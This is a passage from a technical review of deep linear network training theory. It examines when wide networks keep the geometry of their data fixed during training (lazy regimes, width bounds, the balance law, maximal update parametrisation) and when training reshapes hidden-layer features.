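This is less than 0.1 if m is at least about 110(LR)², which keeps the singular values within their bounds. The change needed to fit the data is spread over L layers, so the formula for R has L in its denominator and LR doesn't depend on the depth.

The last part of the proof shows that the loss keeps falling. To first order in η, one gradient step changes the errors by −ηP(F − Y), where P is the tangent kernel evaluated on the training data. When every partial product is at 0.9 of its isometric scale or more, the smallest eigenvalue of P is at least 0.6Lσ²_min(X)/d_y. The higher-order terms cancel at most a sixth of the first-order decrease, so the loss falls by the required factor and the induction continues. Each bound at step t + 1 uses only bounds already established, so the argument isn't circular.

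Writing out m ≥ 110(LR)² gives the theorem's condition on width, with C an unspecified constant:

m ≥ C · r̃κ²(d_y(1 + ‖W*‖²) + log(r/δ)), and m ≥ n.

The step size must be at most d_y/(2L‖X‖²). Under these conditions, every hidden layer of the trained network preserves the distance between any two possible inputs to within 10%. The full product has no such guarantee because training has to turn it into W*.

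### How wide is wide enough

For example, R is 8√10/5, or about 5, for a five-layer network with one output when the training data span ten dimensions and vary equally in all of them, and the initial loss is ‖X‖_F². An initial loss of this size is typical if the targets are about as large as the inputs.

A drift of 5 would change a layer's scaled matrix by at most 5/√m in spectral norm, which is 0.16 at width 1,000 and 0.05 at width 10,000. A square hidden matrix of width 10,000 starts with Frobenius norm 10,000, so a drift of 5 changes the weights as a whole by 0.05%. But the errors of five layers can compound. At width 10,000, the proof's upper bound on the change is 1.05⁵ − 1, or 28%, and the bound falls below 10% only at a width of about 70,000.

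The constant 8 in the drift bound makes this estimate pessimistic. In the lazy limit, gradient descent ends at the nearest weights that fit the data, so each layer in this example drifts by only about 0.9. If the drift were that small, about 2,200 units would be enough.

Uneven data are a bigger problem. The same calculation gives 55 million units for a network with ten outputs and data that vary equally in 784 dimensions. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and if the largest singular value of X is 100 times the smallest, κ² is 100 million. The network learns slowly in the directions where the data barely vary, so the bound has to allow for gradients that accumulate over a very long time.

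### Gaussian weights and the span of the data

A square Gaussian layer shrinks some directions nearly to zero at any width, so Du and Hu can't require every partial product to stay near its isometric scale. Instead, they bound the singular values of products that start at the input, applied to the data X, between (3/4)σ_min(X) and (5/4)‖X‖ times that scale, and those of products that end at the output between 3/4 and 5/4 of it. For square products in the middle of the network, they carry over only the upper bound of order √L from the starting weights.

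This is enough for the induction because the gradient for a layer contains only the features that enter it and the product that leads from it to the output. The middle products come in only when we expand the effect of the drift. The drift bound has the same form as before, with 24 in place of 8. The width condition is

m ≥ C · L · max{rκ³d_y(1 + ‖W*‖²), rκ³log(r/δ), log L}.

Compared with the orthogonal case, there is an extra factor of L, which comes from the √L bound on the middle products. There is also an extra factor of κ, because the drift must now be small compared with the variation in the directions where the data vary least.

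Du and Hu wrote about convergence and not about distances, but their proof implies a result about distances. Their inequality (16) is that, at every step t and for every hidden layer i,

‖(W_{i:1}(t) − W_{i:1}(0))X‖ ≤ 0.05 · m^(i/2) · σ_min(X).

We can write any vector v in the span of the data as Xc, where ‖c‖ is at most ‖v‖/σ_min(X). Multiplying both sides by ‖c‖ gives

‖(W_{i:1}(t) − W_{i:1}(0))v‖ ≤ 0.05 · m^(i/2) · ‖v‖.

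Training changes the image of v by at most 5% of the length of v, once the image is divided by the isometric scale m^(i/2). The difference between any two data points lies in the span, so this bound applies to every distance in the data set.

Du and Hu's result for random weights, combined with a union bound over all pairs of data points, shows that the distances between data points stay within 10% of their original values before training. After any number of training steps, these distances are therefore between 0.85 and 1.15 times their original values at every hidden layer. For arbitrary vectors in the span, including those along which the data barely vary, the range is 0.8 to 1.2 before training and 0.75 to 1.25 after it.

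The 5% figure comes from a bound that falls in proportion to 1/√m, so making the network a hundred times wider reduces it to 0.5%. The calculation also works for an input outside the training set, provided the input doesn't depend on the initial weights. It doesn't work for every vector a square middle layer could receive, because those layers weren't near isometries before training.

### Why Gaussian weights need width nearly proportional to depth

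Hu and colleagues show that the factor of L in Du and Hu's condition is almost unavoidable. If no layer is wider than a constant times L^(1−γ), for some γ between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times ‖Y‖_F² for a number of steps that grows exponentially in L^γ. The result assumes that L is large, X and Y have Frobenius norms of order 1, and the step size isn't exponentially large.

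The proof starts with a single vector, whose squared length a Gaussian layer of width d preserves on average. The layer multiplies the length itself by a factor whose mean is at most 1 − 0.1/d, so L/10 layers of width L^(1−γ) shrink the expected length by a factor exponential in L^γ. A net argument extends this to every vector, so any product of at least L/10 consecutive layers has an exponentially small spectral norm. By the normal approximation for random layers, 10,000 layers of 100 units would shrink a typical vector by a factor of about 10²².

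The network's output is then practically zero, and the loss is about half of ‖Y‖_F². The gradient for any layer contains the product of all the layers before it and the product of all those after it. At least one of these is long, so the gradient is exponentially small too. Hu and colleagues show that this remains true throughout a small neighbourhood of the initial weights, and that the gradients inside it are so small that leaving it takes exponentially many steps. (Their own training runs show a boundary at a fixed ratio of width to depth.)

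These networks also stay near their starting weights, but only because they aren't learning. Their random layers had already badly distorted the geometry of the data before training began.

### The theorem about neighbour graphs

Hehl and colleagues proved their Theorem 3.2 for a different kind of network, a two-layer ReLU network

f(x) = a·ReLU(Wx/√m),

whose output weights a stay fixed at +1 or −1. Gradient descent trains W on the squared error over N examples. The theorem is about the features just before the ReLU, which are Wx/√m. Take a finite set of points such that the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour is at most (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) times the distance to its (k + 1)-th. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the map x ↦ Wx/√m leaves the k-nearest-neighbour graph of these points unchanged after any number of training steps. The condition is on plain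 distances this time, not squared ones, so ε = 0.1 requires a gap of 22% instead of 10.6%.

The bound on drift comes from Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They assume that the inputs have length 1, that the targets are bounded, and that no two inputs are parallel. Their key quantity is λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the N × N matrix with entries

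xᵢ·xⱼ · P(w·xᵢ ≥ 0 and w·xⱼ ≥ 0),

where w is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. This matrix is the tangent kernel of the infinitely wide network when only W is trained, and λ₀ controls how fast the errors decay. Let u be the initial outputs on the training set and y the targets. Each unit's gradient carries a factor 1/√m, and the errors decay exponentially, so the gradients again sum to something finite. Du and colleagues conclude that no row of W ever moves further than

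4√N‖u − y‖ / (λ₀√m).

Hehl and colleagues note that a matrix whose m rows are all this short has a spectral norm of at most √m times the bound. Dividing by √m to get the scaled matrix A returns the same number, which is at most ε/2 if

m ≥ 64N‖u − y‖² / (ε²λ₀²).

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma ensures that the random starting matrix changes no squared distance by more than a fraction ε/2. For any two points x and z, adding the two effects gives

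‖Ax − Az‖ ≤ (√(1 + ε/2) + ε/2)‖x − z‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − z‖,

and similarly ‖Ax − Az‖ is at least (1 − ε)‖x − z‖. As with random weights, the gap then prevents any outsider from overtaking a neighbour.

The proof is correct, but it requires enormous widths. Besides the condition just given, the theorem also uses Du and colleagues' requirement that m be at least a constant times N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The diagonal entries of the matrix are all ½, so λ₀ can't exceed ½. Even at that value, with 50 training examples and δ = 0.05, the expression is 2 × 10¹⁵ before multiplying by the constant. The condition that Hehl and colleagues add requires far less width, about 96 million units for ε = 0.1 and targets of ±1.

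λ₀ = ½ is also unrealistic for data with any neighbourhood structure. λ₀ has this value when all inputs are perpendicular to each other. Such inputs are also equally far apart, so no point has a gap after its k-th neighbour. Dense data again greatly increase the width the guarantee requires. If just two training inputs are at an angle of 0.1 radians, λ₀ is below 0.019, and the inherited width grows by a factor of more than 500,000.

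Most of this required width comes from the ReLU. Du and colleagues need almost every unit to stay on or off for the same inputs throughout training, so they keep each row's drift below a constant times δλ₀/N². Linear units don't switch on and off, so a linear layer doesn't need this bound. For the two-layer linear network at the start of this section, the scaled drift is exactly ‖v‖/√m. With 50 points in three dimensions and a target function with ‖w‖ = 1, ‖v‖ is about 2, so 1,600 units keep the drift below 0.05. The random starting matrix needs about 18,200 units to achieve the same accuracy on squared distances. So in this linear case, the random starting matrix determines the required width, and training adds very little.

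Du and colleagues also prove convergence in continuous time when both layers are trained, instead of keeping the output weights fixed, with only an extra logarithmic factor in the width.

### What this establishes for deep linear networks

Theorem 3.2 covers one layer of a shallow network, so it doesn't support Hehl and colleagues' conclusion about deep linear networks. It also can't show that the ReLU lets training change the geometry, because applying a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. In this regime, the features after the ReLU therefore also stay within (ε/2)‖x‖ of their initial values.

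The two papers on deep linear networks supply most of what is missing. For orthogonal weights, the theorem of Hu and colleagues covers every hidden layer and every possible input. Hehl and colleagues assume Gaussian weights, and the bound derived from their inequality (16) covers every hidden layer and all distances between data points. Together with the argument about gaps, this bound also implies that the neighbour graph is preserved if each point's (k + 1)-th neighbour is at least 1.15/0.85, or about 1.35, times as far away as its k-th. The required ratio is smaller for wider networks. Under the conditions of these theorems, then, wide deep linear networks keep the geometry of their data fixed during training.

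The theorems require the scaling that makes training lazy, a small step size, and the use of the whole training set at every step, which excludes a lot of ordinary practice. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) study training on random samples of the data, with a regularised squared loss, in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*. They prove that the weights remain bounded and approach the set of critical points, where the gradient is zero, but this doesn't guarantee that the weights stay close to their starting values.

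The bound also depends on the squared error. Classifiers usually minimise a logistic loss, which no finite weights can reduce to zero. Du and Hu cite work by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky showing that gradient descent on deep linear classifiers still drives the loss to zero. The outputs and weights must then grow without limit, so a bound on the weights' drift can hold only for a limited training time.

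### Sharper widths from 2025 and 2026

The sixth power of N comes from the proof technique. Du and colleagues used only simple concentration inequalities and expected that better ones would lower it. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) still gives N⁶/λ₀⁴ as the width these kernel-based analyses require. It credits Ji and Telgarsky (2020) with reducing the required width to a power of a logarithm for logistic loss. Their requirement can't simply replace the one in Theorem 3.2, because that theorem's drift bound relies on the exponential decay of the squared error.

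For linear networks, the sharpest recent width condition comes from Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*. They divide the output by m instead of √m, so that the weights of both layers move substantially, and they let every unit's incoming and outgoing weights start as an independent draw from one distribution. The loss then falls exponentially, at no less than 1 − ε times the guaranteed rate for infinite width, if

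m ≥ C(r₀ + log(2/δ))/ε².

Here r₀ is the rank of the covariance matrix of a unit's weights. It is n + d_y for independent normal weights and can be as small as the smaller of n and d_y. For 784 inputs and ten outputs, r₀ is at most 794. Neither the number of training examples nor the condition number of the data appears in the formula.

This width requirement is for convergence rather than fixed geometry, but Zhang and Peyré's proof also contains a one-sided result about geometry. Certain combinations of the weights stay exactly constant during continuous-time training, which bounds the first layer's singular values from below. If all weights start with variance 1, the squared singular values of the scaled matrix A never fall below 1 − ε. The layer can therefore stretch distances as much as the target requires, but it can shrink them only slightly.

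Other recent papers also prove convergence without keeping the weights near their starting point:

- *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) surveys conditions on conserved quantities and layer widths that make the loss of a deep linear network fall exponentially.
- *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) analyses two-layer ReLU networks whose width need only exceed about the logarithm of the number of examples. The starting weights are close to zero, and training creates new active units one after another.
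- Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, need no minimum width at all, and their result covers linear networks of any depth from any starting point. They prove only that the smallest gradient seen so far tends to zero, which doesn't guarantee that the network fits the data.

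## Exact results on linear networks whose geometry does change

The two-layer network that opened the previous section keeps its features almost still because it divides its output by √m. If it divides by m instead, the geometry changes at every width. Let f(x) = a·(Wx)/m, with the output weights a still fixed at +1 or −1, and let â = a/√m, which has length 1. In terms of the scaled matrix A = W/√m, the network is

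f(x) = â·(Ax).

The output is now the component of the features along â, without the factor √m that lets the lazy network fit the data with a tiny change in its features. Fitting the data therefore requires a larger change in the features.

The drift in A is âvᵀ, where v is again the correction to the overall linear map that fits the data. Its spectral norm is ‖v‖, compared with ‖v‖/√m before. If δ is the difference between two inputs, then in a wide layer

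‖(A + âvᵀ)δ‖² ≈ ‖δ‖² + (v·δ)².

The outputs start close to zero, so v·δ is the difference between the two outputs after training. Training therefore adds the squared difference in outputs to the squared distance. Two images at distance 1 with targets +1 and −1 end up √5, or about 2.24, apart, while two images with the same target stay at distance 1. Widening the layer only makes the formula more accurate. (The gradients are smaller with this scaling, so the learning rate has to be m times larger for training to take the same number of steps.)

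### Output scale and the size of the starting weights

Varying α in f(x) = α â·(Ax) gives a continuous range between these two networks. The drift has spectral norm ‖v‖/α, so α = 1 gives the network above and α = √m gives the lazy one. With α = 10, the distance between the two images with opposite targets grows from 1 to about 1.02, whether the layer has 10,000 units or a million.

Chizat and colleagues prove a version of this for almost any smooth model. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a factor α, the weights move by at most a constant times 1/α over a fixed training time. The output has to start at zero because a large α would otherwise magnify the random initial output. The practical recipe in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) is to subtract the initial output from the network's output before multiplying by α, and to divide the learning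 rate by α². Without the smaller learning rate, the output would change α² times as fast, because α multiplies both the gradient and the effect of each weight change on the output.

Larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger α. Multiplying every weight of an L-layer linear network by c multiplies its output by c^L, and Chizat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying α by c^L, as long as the initial output stays bounded. Doubling the starting weights of a ten-layer network is therefore like multiplying α by 1,024.

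Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied how the size of the starting weights interacts with width. Their networks are products W_L⋯W₁ with hidden layers of width m. The starting weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance m^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller weights. They calculated how far the starting weights are from the nearest global minimum, where the loss is as low as it can be, and from the nearest saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall.

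When γ is between 1 − 1/L and 1, the distance to the nearest minimum shrinks like m^(−(1−γ)(L−1)/2). The hidden matrices stretch a typical vector by about m^((1−γ)/2). Dividing the distance by this stretch shows that a perfect fit requires a relative change of order m^(−L(1−γ)/2). At γ = 1 − 1/L, which is equivalent to the scaling in neural tangent kernel theory, the relative change is of order 1/√m, as in the lazy two-layer network. At γ = 1, the hidden layers start at their isometric scale, and the distance to the nearest minimum no longer depends on width. For γ above 1, the network starts close to a saddle, and wider networks start closer to it.

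The same paper includes training runs of four-layer networks with widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. In the lazy case, the loss of the two wider networks fell exponentially from the start. At γ = 1, their loss first stayed on a plateau, which lasted equally long at both widths. With smaller starting weights, the plateau grew longer as the width increased.

### The relative scale of the layers

Two networks with the same overall scale can still differ in how they divide it between their layers. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved this case exactly for two-layer linear networks f(x) = W₂W₁x. They assume that the inputs are white, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, that the hidden layer is as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, and that the starting weights satisfy

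W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI.

A positive λ means that the second layer has the larger weights. Training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, preserves this equation. Suppose that the target map has singular value s in some direction. Once the network has learned the target map, its first layer stretches that direction by

√( √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 ),

and the second layer supplies the rest of the factor s.

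The table applies this formula to a target with singular values 4 and 1. If the first layer starts as a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, the ratio in the last column starts at 1.

| λ | Stretch by the first layer where s = 4 | Stretch where s = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 4.56 | 4.48 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 3.93 |

With λ = −20, the first layer remains nearly an isometry, up to its overall scale. With λ = 20, it distorts the inputs almost as much as the target map does. Yet the tangent kernel barely changes in either network, so both are close to lazy. When λ is large and positive, the first layer's features are so small that they contribute almost nothing to the kernel, so they can change completely without affecting it. Dominé and colleagues call this the semi-structured lazy regime. A constant kernel therefore does not show that a hidden layer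 has kept its geometry.

λ also determines the order in which the network learns the target's singular directions. When the network starts aligned with these directions and |λ| is large, it learns them all at the same exponential rate. When λ is zero, it learns each direction along an S-shaped curve, starting with those where s is largest.

The network's shape also matters. Suppose there are more inputs than hidden units and the first layer has much larger weights than the second. The hidden layer initially receives only a random low-dimensional projection of the input, and the target usually depends on a different projection. Changing the second layer cannot recover the information lost in the first. Dominé and colleagues found that such networks begin lazily and change their features after a delay that depends on the size of λ.

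### Learning rates and the spectral condition

Learning rates can also determine the regime, because they can vary by layer and with width. Yang and colleagues combine all these settings into a single condition on spectral norms. For a layer with m_in inputs and m_out outputs, the spectral norms of the weight matrix and of its updates should both be proportional to √(m_out/m_in) as the width grows. For a square hidden matrix, neither norm then grows or shrinks with width.

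As in the earlier one-step calculation, an update of this size moves the features of its training example by a fixed proportion at every width, unless changes from earlier layers cancel it. If the norms grow any faster than the condition allows, training blows up in wide networks, which is why the resulting scaling rules are called the maximal update parametrisation. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived these rules earlier by a much longer argument.

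The table gives the rules, up to constant factors, for a network with n inputs, hidden layers of width m and one output. It also compares them with the neural tangent parametrisation, which the theorems on lazy training use.

| Layer | Starting standard deviation, maximal update | Learning rate, maximal update | Starting standard deviation, neural tangent | Learning rate, neural tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
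| First | 1/√n | m/n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Hidden | 1/√m | 1 | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Last | 1/m | 1/m | 1/√m | 1/m |

The hidden weights start at the same size in both versions. In the neural tangent version, the last layer's weights are √m times larger, which makes the hidden layers' gradients √m times larger, but the learning rate for those layers is m times smaller. The hidden updates are therefore √m times smaller, and they vanish in the limit of infinite width.

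A small change to a weight matrix can substantially change its geometry. Let W be a 4,096 by 4,096 orthogonal matrix and x a unit vector. If training adds (Wx)xᵀ, a rank-one update of spectral norm 1, the relative drift in Frobenius norm is 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 1.6%. But the new matrix doubles the length of x, while vectors perpendicular to x keep their length. If ten successive layers each did this to their input, x would become 1,024 times as long, although each matrix had moved by only about 1.6%.

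Random test vectors would not reveal the change. A random unit vector has a squared component of about 1/4,096 along x, so the update changes its length by only about 0.04%. The training data lie along x, the direction that the update changes. Neither a test on random inputs nor a small total drift can therefore prove that the geometry is fixed.

Real training steps average over many examples, so their updates don't have rank one, but they come fairly close. Yang and colleagues computed updates for a hidden layer of 300 units on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Even for large batches, the stable rank stayed below 10, out of a possible 300.

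They also trained three-layer ReLU networks with widths from 16 to 4,096 to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in 200 of these photographs. Under the maximal update parametrisation, the relative changes in the second layer's pre-ReLU features and in the spectral norm of its weights were roughly the same at every width, while the relative change in Frobenius norm fell as width increased. Under the neural tangent parametrisation, the changes in features and in spectral norm both fell like 1/√m.

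### Learning one direction at a time

The spectral condition gives only the size of the change. Saxe and colleagues found its shape by solving the gradient flow equations for linear networks with white inputs. In this setting, the target map consists of separate modes, each of which sends an input direction v_i to an output direction u_i and multiplies its length by s_i.

Suppose that the first layer of a two-layer network sends v_i to some hidden direction and stretches it by a, that the second layer sends this hidden direction to u_i and stretches it by b, and that different modes use perpendicular hidden directions. The modes then never interact, and each follows

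τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one over the learning rate. Both layers grow as long as their product ab is below the target s. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product p = ab is

p(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/p₀),

where p₀ is its starting value. This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at time (τ/2s)·log(s/p₀ − 1). The number of hidden units doesn't appear in the equations, as long as there are enough of them to give every mode its own direction.

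Two modes with s = 4 and s = 1, both starting from p₀ = 0.001, show how the hidden layer's geometry changes. The first layer stretches each direction by √p. Both stretch factors start at 0.032, so the layer is initially an isometry up to scale. The strong mode reaches half its final strength at time 1.04τ, and the weak one at 3.45τ. At time 2τ, the stretch factors are 2.00 and 0.23, so the layer stretches the strong direction almost nine times as much as the weak one. At the end of training, the factors are 2 and 1. The distortion is therefore greatest in the middle of training, when the network has learned the strong mode but not yet the weak one.

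For L layers that start with equal stretch factors, the same argument gives

τ dp/dt = L·p^(2−2/L)·(s − p).

When p is small, the factor p^(2−2/L) is much smaller for a deep network than for a shallow one, so deep networks with small starting weights spend longer on the initial plateau and then learn more suddenly.

The solution assumes that the weights start out aligned with the modes of the target. Saxe and colleagues compared it with a simulation that started from small random weights. The simulated network had 32 hidden units and was trained to associate each of 32 perpendicular input patterns with a list of 1,000 features. The predicted curves matched the simulation reasonably well, though the network learned somewhat later than predicted because modes that aren't perpendicular at first compete with each other.

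Jacot, Ged and colleagues prove part of this picture without assuming alignment. In the limit where the initial weights go to zero, a network of any fixed width leaves the saddle at the origin along the path of a network with one unit per layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. This happens with probability 1 for networks of up to three layers, and with probability at least one half for deeper ones. They conjecture that training then visits a series of saddles whose linear maps have increasing rank. In one of their runs, a four-layer network of width 100 was trained to fill in a 10 by 10 matrix of rank 3, and its loss passed through three plateaus.

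### The balance law

To find the final geometry of each layer, we need to know how the layers divide the work. For gradient flow there is an exact answer. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the overall map W_L⋯W₁, and let W_{j:i} again be the product W_j⋯W_i. Each layer follows

dW_l/dt = −W_{L:l+1}ᵀ G W_{l−1:1}ᵀ.

Multiplying this on the right by W_lᵀ gives −W_{L:l+1}ᵀ G W_{l:1}ᵀ. Multiplying the corresponding equation for layer l + 1 on the left by W_{l+1}ᵀ gives exactly the same matrix. Adding each result to its own transpose shows that W_lW_lᵀ and W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} change at the same rate, so

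W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ

stays constant throughout training. This holds for every loss that depends only on the overall map. The quantity a² − b² in the equations of Saxe and colleagues is a special case.

A network is balanced if these differences are all zero. Square layers that start as orthogonal matrices of the same scale are exactly balanced, and small random weights are approximately balanced because all the terms are small. Write P for the overall map of a balanced network. The innermost factor in PᵀP is W_LᵀW_L, which we can replace by W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ. Repeating the replacement one layer at a time gives

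PᵀP = (W₁ᵀW₁)^L.

So if the overall map has singular value s in some direction, the first layer has singular value s^(1/L) in that direction. Because the layers are balanced, the other layers have the same nonzero singular values. The same calculation for the first l layers gives W_{l:1}ᵀW_{l:1} = (W₁ᵀW₁)^l, so together they stretch that direction by s^(l/L).

| Overall singular value | Each layer, if L = 2 | Each layer, if L = 10 | First 5 of 10 layers together |
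|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

In the ten-layer network, each layer scales the two directions that matter for the task by 1.15 and 1, so it is within 15% of an isometry on the plane they span. As the depth L grows, s^(1/L) approaches 1 for any fixed s above zero, so each layer of a deep balanced network is nearly an isometry on the task's subspace. But every layer also shrinks the unused directions, and after a few layers they have almost vanished. The small distortions on the task's subspace also accumulate, since across all the layers they multiply to the full factor of 4.

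Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so the law holds only approximately. In a step of size η, the terms proportional to η cancel as before, but terms proportional to η² remain. Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020), in *Balancedness and Alignment are Unlikely in Linear Neural Networks*, studied alignment, a weaker property that requires neighbouring layers to share their singular directions but not their singular values. For the squared error and at least three square layers, they proved that gradient descent can keep a network aligned all the way to a perfect fit only if the matrices of inputs and targets have the same right singular vectors. This condition holds for white inputs and for networks trained to reproduce their own input. It fails for most classification data, so there the exact powers s^(1/L) are an idealisation that is accurate when the steps are small.

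Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, works in the opposite direction. Under gradient flow, weight decay of strength β makes the difference between neighbouring layers shrink like e^(−2βt), according to a lemma by Kobayashi and colleagues that Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) use in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. A network that starts unbalanced therefore becomes balanced if it trains for long enough.

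The Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that, in a trained network with first-layer weights W₁, W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to a power of the average gradient outer product. This matrix is the average of ggᵀ over the data, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. It is largest in the directions to which the output is most sensitive. After the first layer, the squared distance between two points that differ by δ is δᵀW₁ᵀW₁δ, so if the ansatz holds, the network's sensitivities determine the geometry of its first layer.

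A linear network has the same gradient everywhere, so its average gradient outer product is PᵀP. For balanced networks, PᵀP = (W₁ᵀW₁)^L, which proves the ansatz with power 1/L. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the two-layer case, with power 1/2, in 2024. Tansley and colleagues extended the result to any depth, and to unbalanced networks with weight decay, for which it becomes exact as training continues. In an experiment with five linear layers and an unbalanced start, the cosine similarity between the two sides of the ansatz was 0.915 before training and 1.000 after.

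The ansatz can fail in ReLU networks. One counterexample has two inputs and a target equal to the sum of their positive parts. A network with two hidden units computes this target exactly when W₁ is the identity, which makes W₁ᵀW₁ the identity too. But if the inputs fall equally often in each quadrant, the average gradient outer product has unequal eigenvalues, 3/4 and 1/4, so no positive power of it is a multiple of the identity.

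### Most directions never change

The balance law also limits how many singular values can change. Suppose that all hidden layers are m by m, as is the first, and that they start as ε times an orthogonal matrix. The last layer has d_y outputs and starts as ε times a matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1. Let Π be the projection onto the d_y hidden directions that the last layer initially keeps. The law then says that at every later time

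W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = ε²I + W_LᵀW_L − ε²Π.

The last two terms each have rank at most d_y, so they can change at most 2d_y eigenvalues of ε²I. The other m − 2d_y singular values of W_{L−1} stay exactly at ε, and the earlier layers have the same singular values because they are balanced with each other. With ten outputs and a width of 4,096, at least 4,076 singular values in each of these layers never change, whatever the data and the loss.

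Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, proved a stronger version for white inputs and the squared error. It holds for gradient descent with finite steps and shows that the singular directions of the unchanged part also stay fixed. If the network has as many outputs as inputs and the target has rank r, training again changes each layer only within a subspace of 2r dimensions, while the remaining singular values stay equal and shrink slightly. In their example, a three-layer network of width 30 learned a target of rank 3. Six of the first layer's singular values could change, and the other 24 stayed together near their starting value.

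Training changes only a few directions in such a layer, so a histogram of its singular values would look almost the same before and after. Those few directions determine the output, and in classification they are the ones that separate the classes. The effect on the rest of the geometry depends on ε. With ε = 1, the layer is still an exact isometry on the unchanged directions. With ε = 0.01, the unchanged directions are negligible next to the learned ones, so the layer is close to a low-rank matrix. Weight decay moves any such network towards low rank, because it shrinks the unused singular values to zero.

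Extra width only adds more unused directions. Yaras and colleagues used this fact to replace wide linear networks with much narrower ones that follow nearly the same path during training.

### Linear layers that pull classes together

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, applied these ideas to classification. Their data consist of K classes with q inputs each, and all inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other and have length close to 1. To measure how compact the classes are, they divide the spread of the features within classes by the spread between the class averages. Their main theorem is that each layer of a trained linear network multiplies this ratio by about

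ε²/q^(1/L),

where ε is again the size of the unused singular values.

The balance law explains the formula. For each class, the sum of its inputs divided by √q is a unit vector. The network has to map every input to its class label, so it stretches this vector by √q, and each of the L layers therefore stretches it by q^(1/(2L)). Inputs of the same class should give the same output, so the differences between them lie in unused directions, and each layer multiplies these differences by about ε. Squaring the two factors and dividing gives the formula.

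With 100 inputs per class, six layers and ε = 0.3, the ratio falls by a factor of 24 in each layer. All inputs start √2 apart. After one layer, two inputs from the same class are 0.42 apart, and two from different classes are 0.47 apart. After five layers the distances are about 0.003 and 0.96, so points from different classes are 280 times as far apart as points from the same class. The nearest-neighbour graph also changes completely. The inputs are all equally close to each other, but from the first layer on, each point's 99 nearest neighbours are the other members of its class. This network has no ReLU, and its width doesn't appear in the formula. It is a direct counterexample to the general conclusion of Hehl and colleagues.

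The theorem assumes three properties of the trained weights: the overall map is the smallest one that fits the data, the layers are approximately balanced, and most singular values are close to ε. Wang and colleagues prove that all three follow from small orthogonal starting weights when the inputs are exactly perpendicular, the number of inputs equals the input dimension, and gradient flow reaches a perfect fit. For other data they rely on experiments. They also measured the ratio in networks with two ReLU layers followed by several linear ones, trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. Although these networks started from the usual random weights, their linear layers still compressed the classes at an approximately geometric rate.

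The same theorem also gives a lower bound on the separation between classes, measured by the angles between class averages. This bound grows linearly with depth, but the paper describes the separation itself as growing linearly. Under the paper's assumptions, the class averages are already almost perpendicular at the input, so the bound shows only that the layers keep the classes apart. The evidence that separation improves from layer to layer comes from the experiments.

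### Training from ordinary random weights

Most of the exact solutions start from small, aligned or orthogonal weights. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) instead analyses deep linear networks with one output that start from normal random weights of the usual size. It uses dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics, to derive equations for the typical course of training as the width, the number of inputs and the number of training examples go to infinity together in fixed ratios.

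Their network divides its output by mγ₀, where γ₀ controls the strength of feature learning and plays the role of 1/α. At each step, gradient descent adds

ηγ₀·ghᵀ/m

to the scaled matrix of a hidden layer, where η is the learning rate. Here h is the sum of the features entering the layer, weighted by the current errors, and g is the signal that comes back from the output. The update has rank one even when the step uses the whole training set, because there is only one output. The lengths of g and h are both proportional to √m, so the spectral norm of the update is a constant times ηγ₀. If γ₀ is the same at every width, as in the maximal update parametrisation, the features of wide networks change as much as those of narrow ones. The neural tangent parametrisation corresponds to γ₀ proportional to 1/√m, and the changes then shrink at that rate. Both regimes therefore occur with the same Gaussian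 starting weights in the hidden layers. As Bhandarkar and Hanin found for a single step, these layers can preserve the data's geometry almost perfectly before training and still lose it during training.

The choice also affects how well a learning rate found on a small network works on a large one. With γ₀ fixed, Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the best learning rate is about the same at all widths, and that wider networks learn faster. In the neural tangent parametrisation the best learning rate increases with width.

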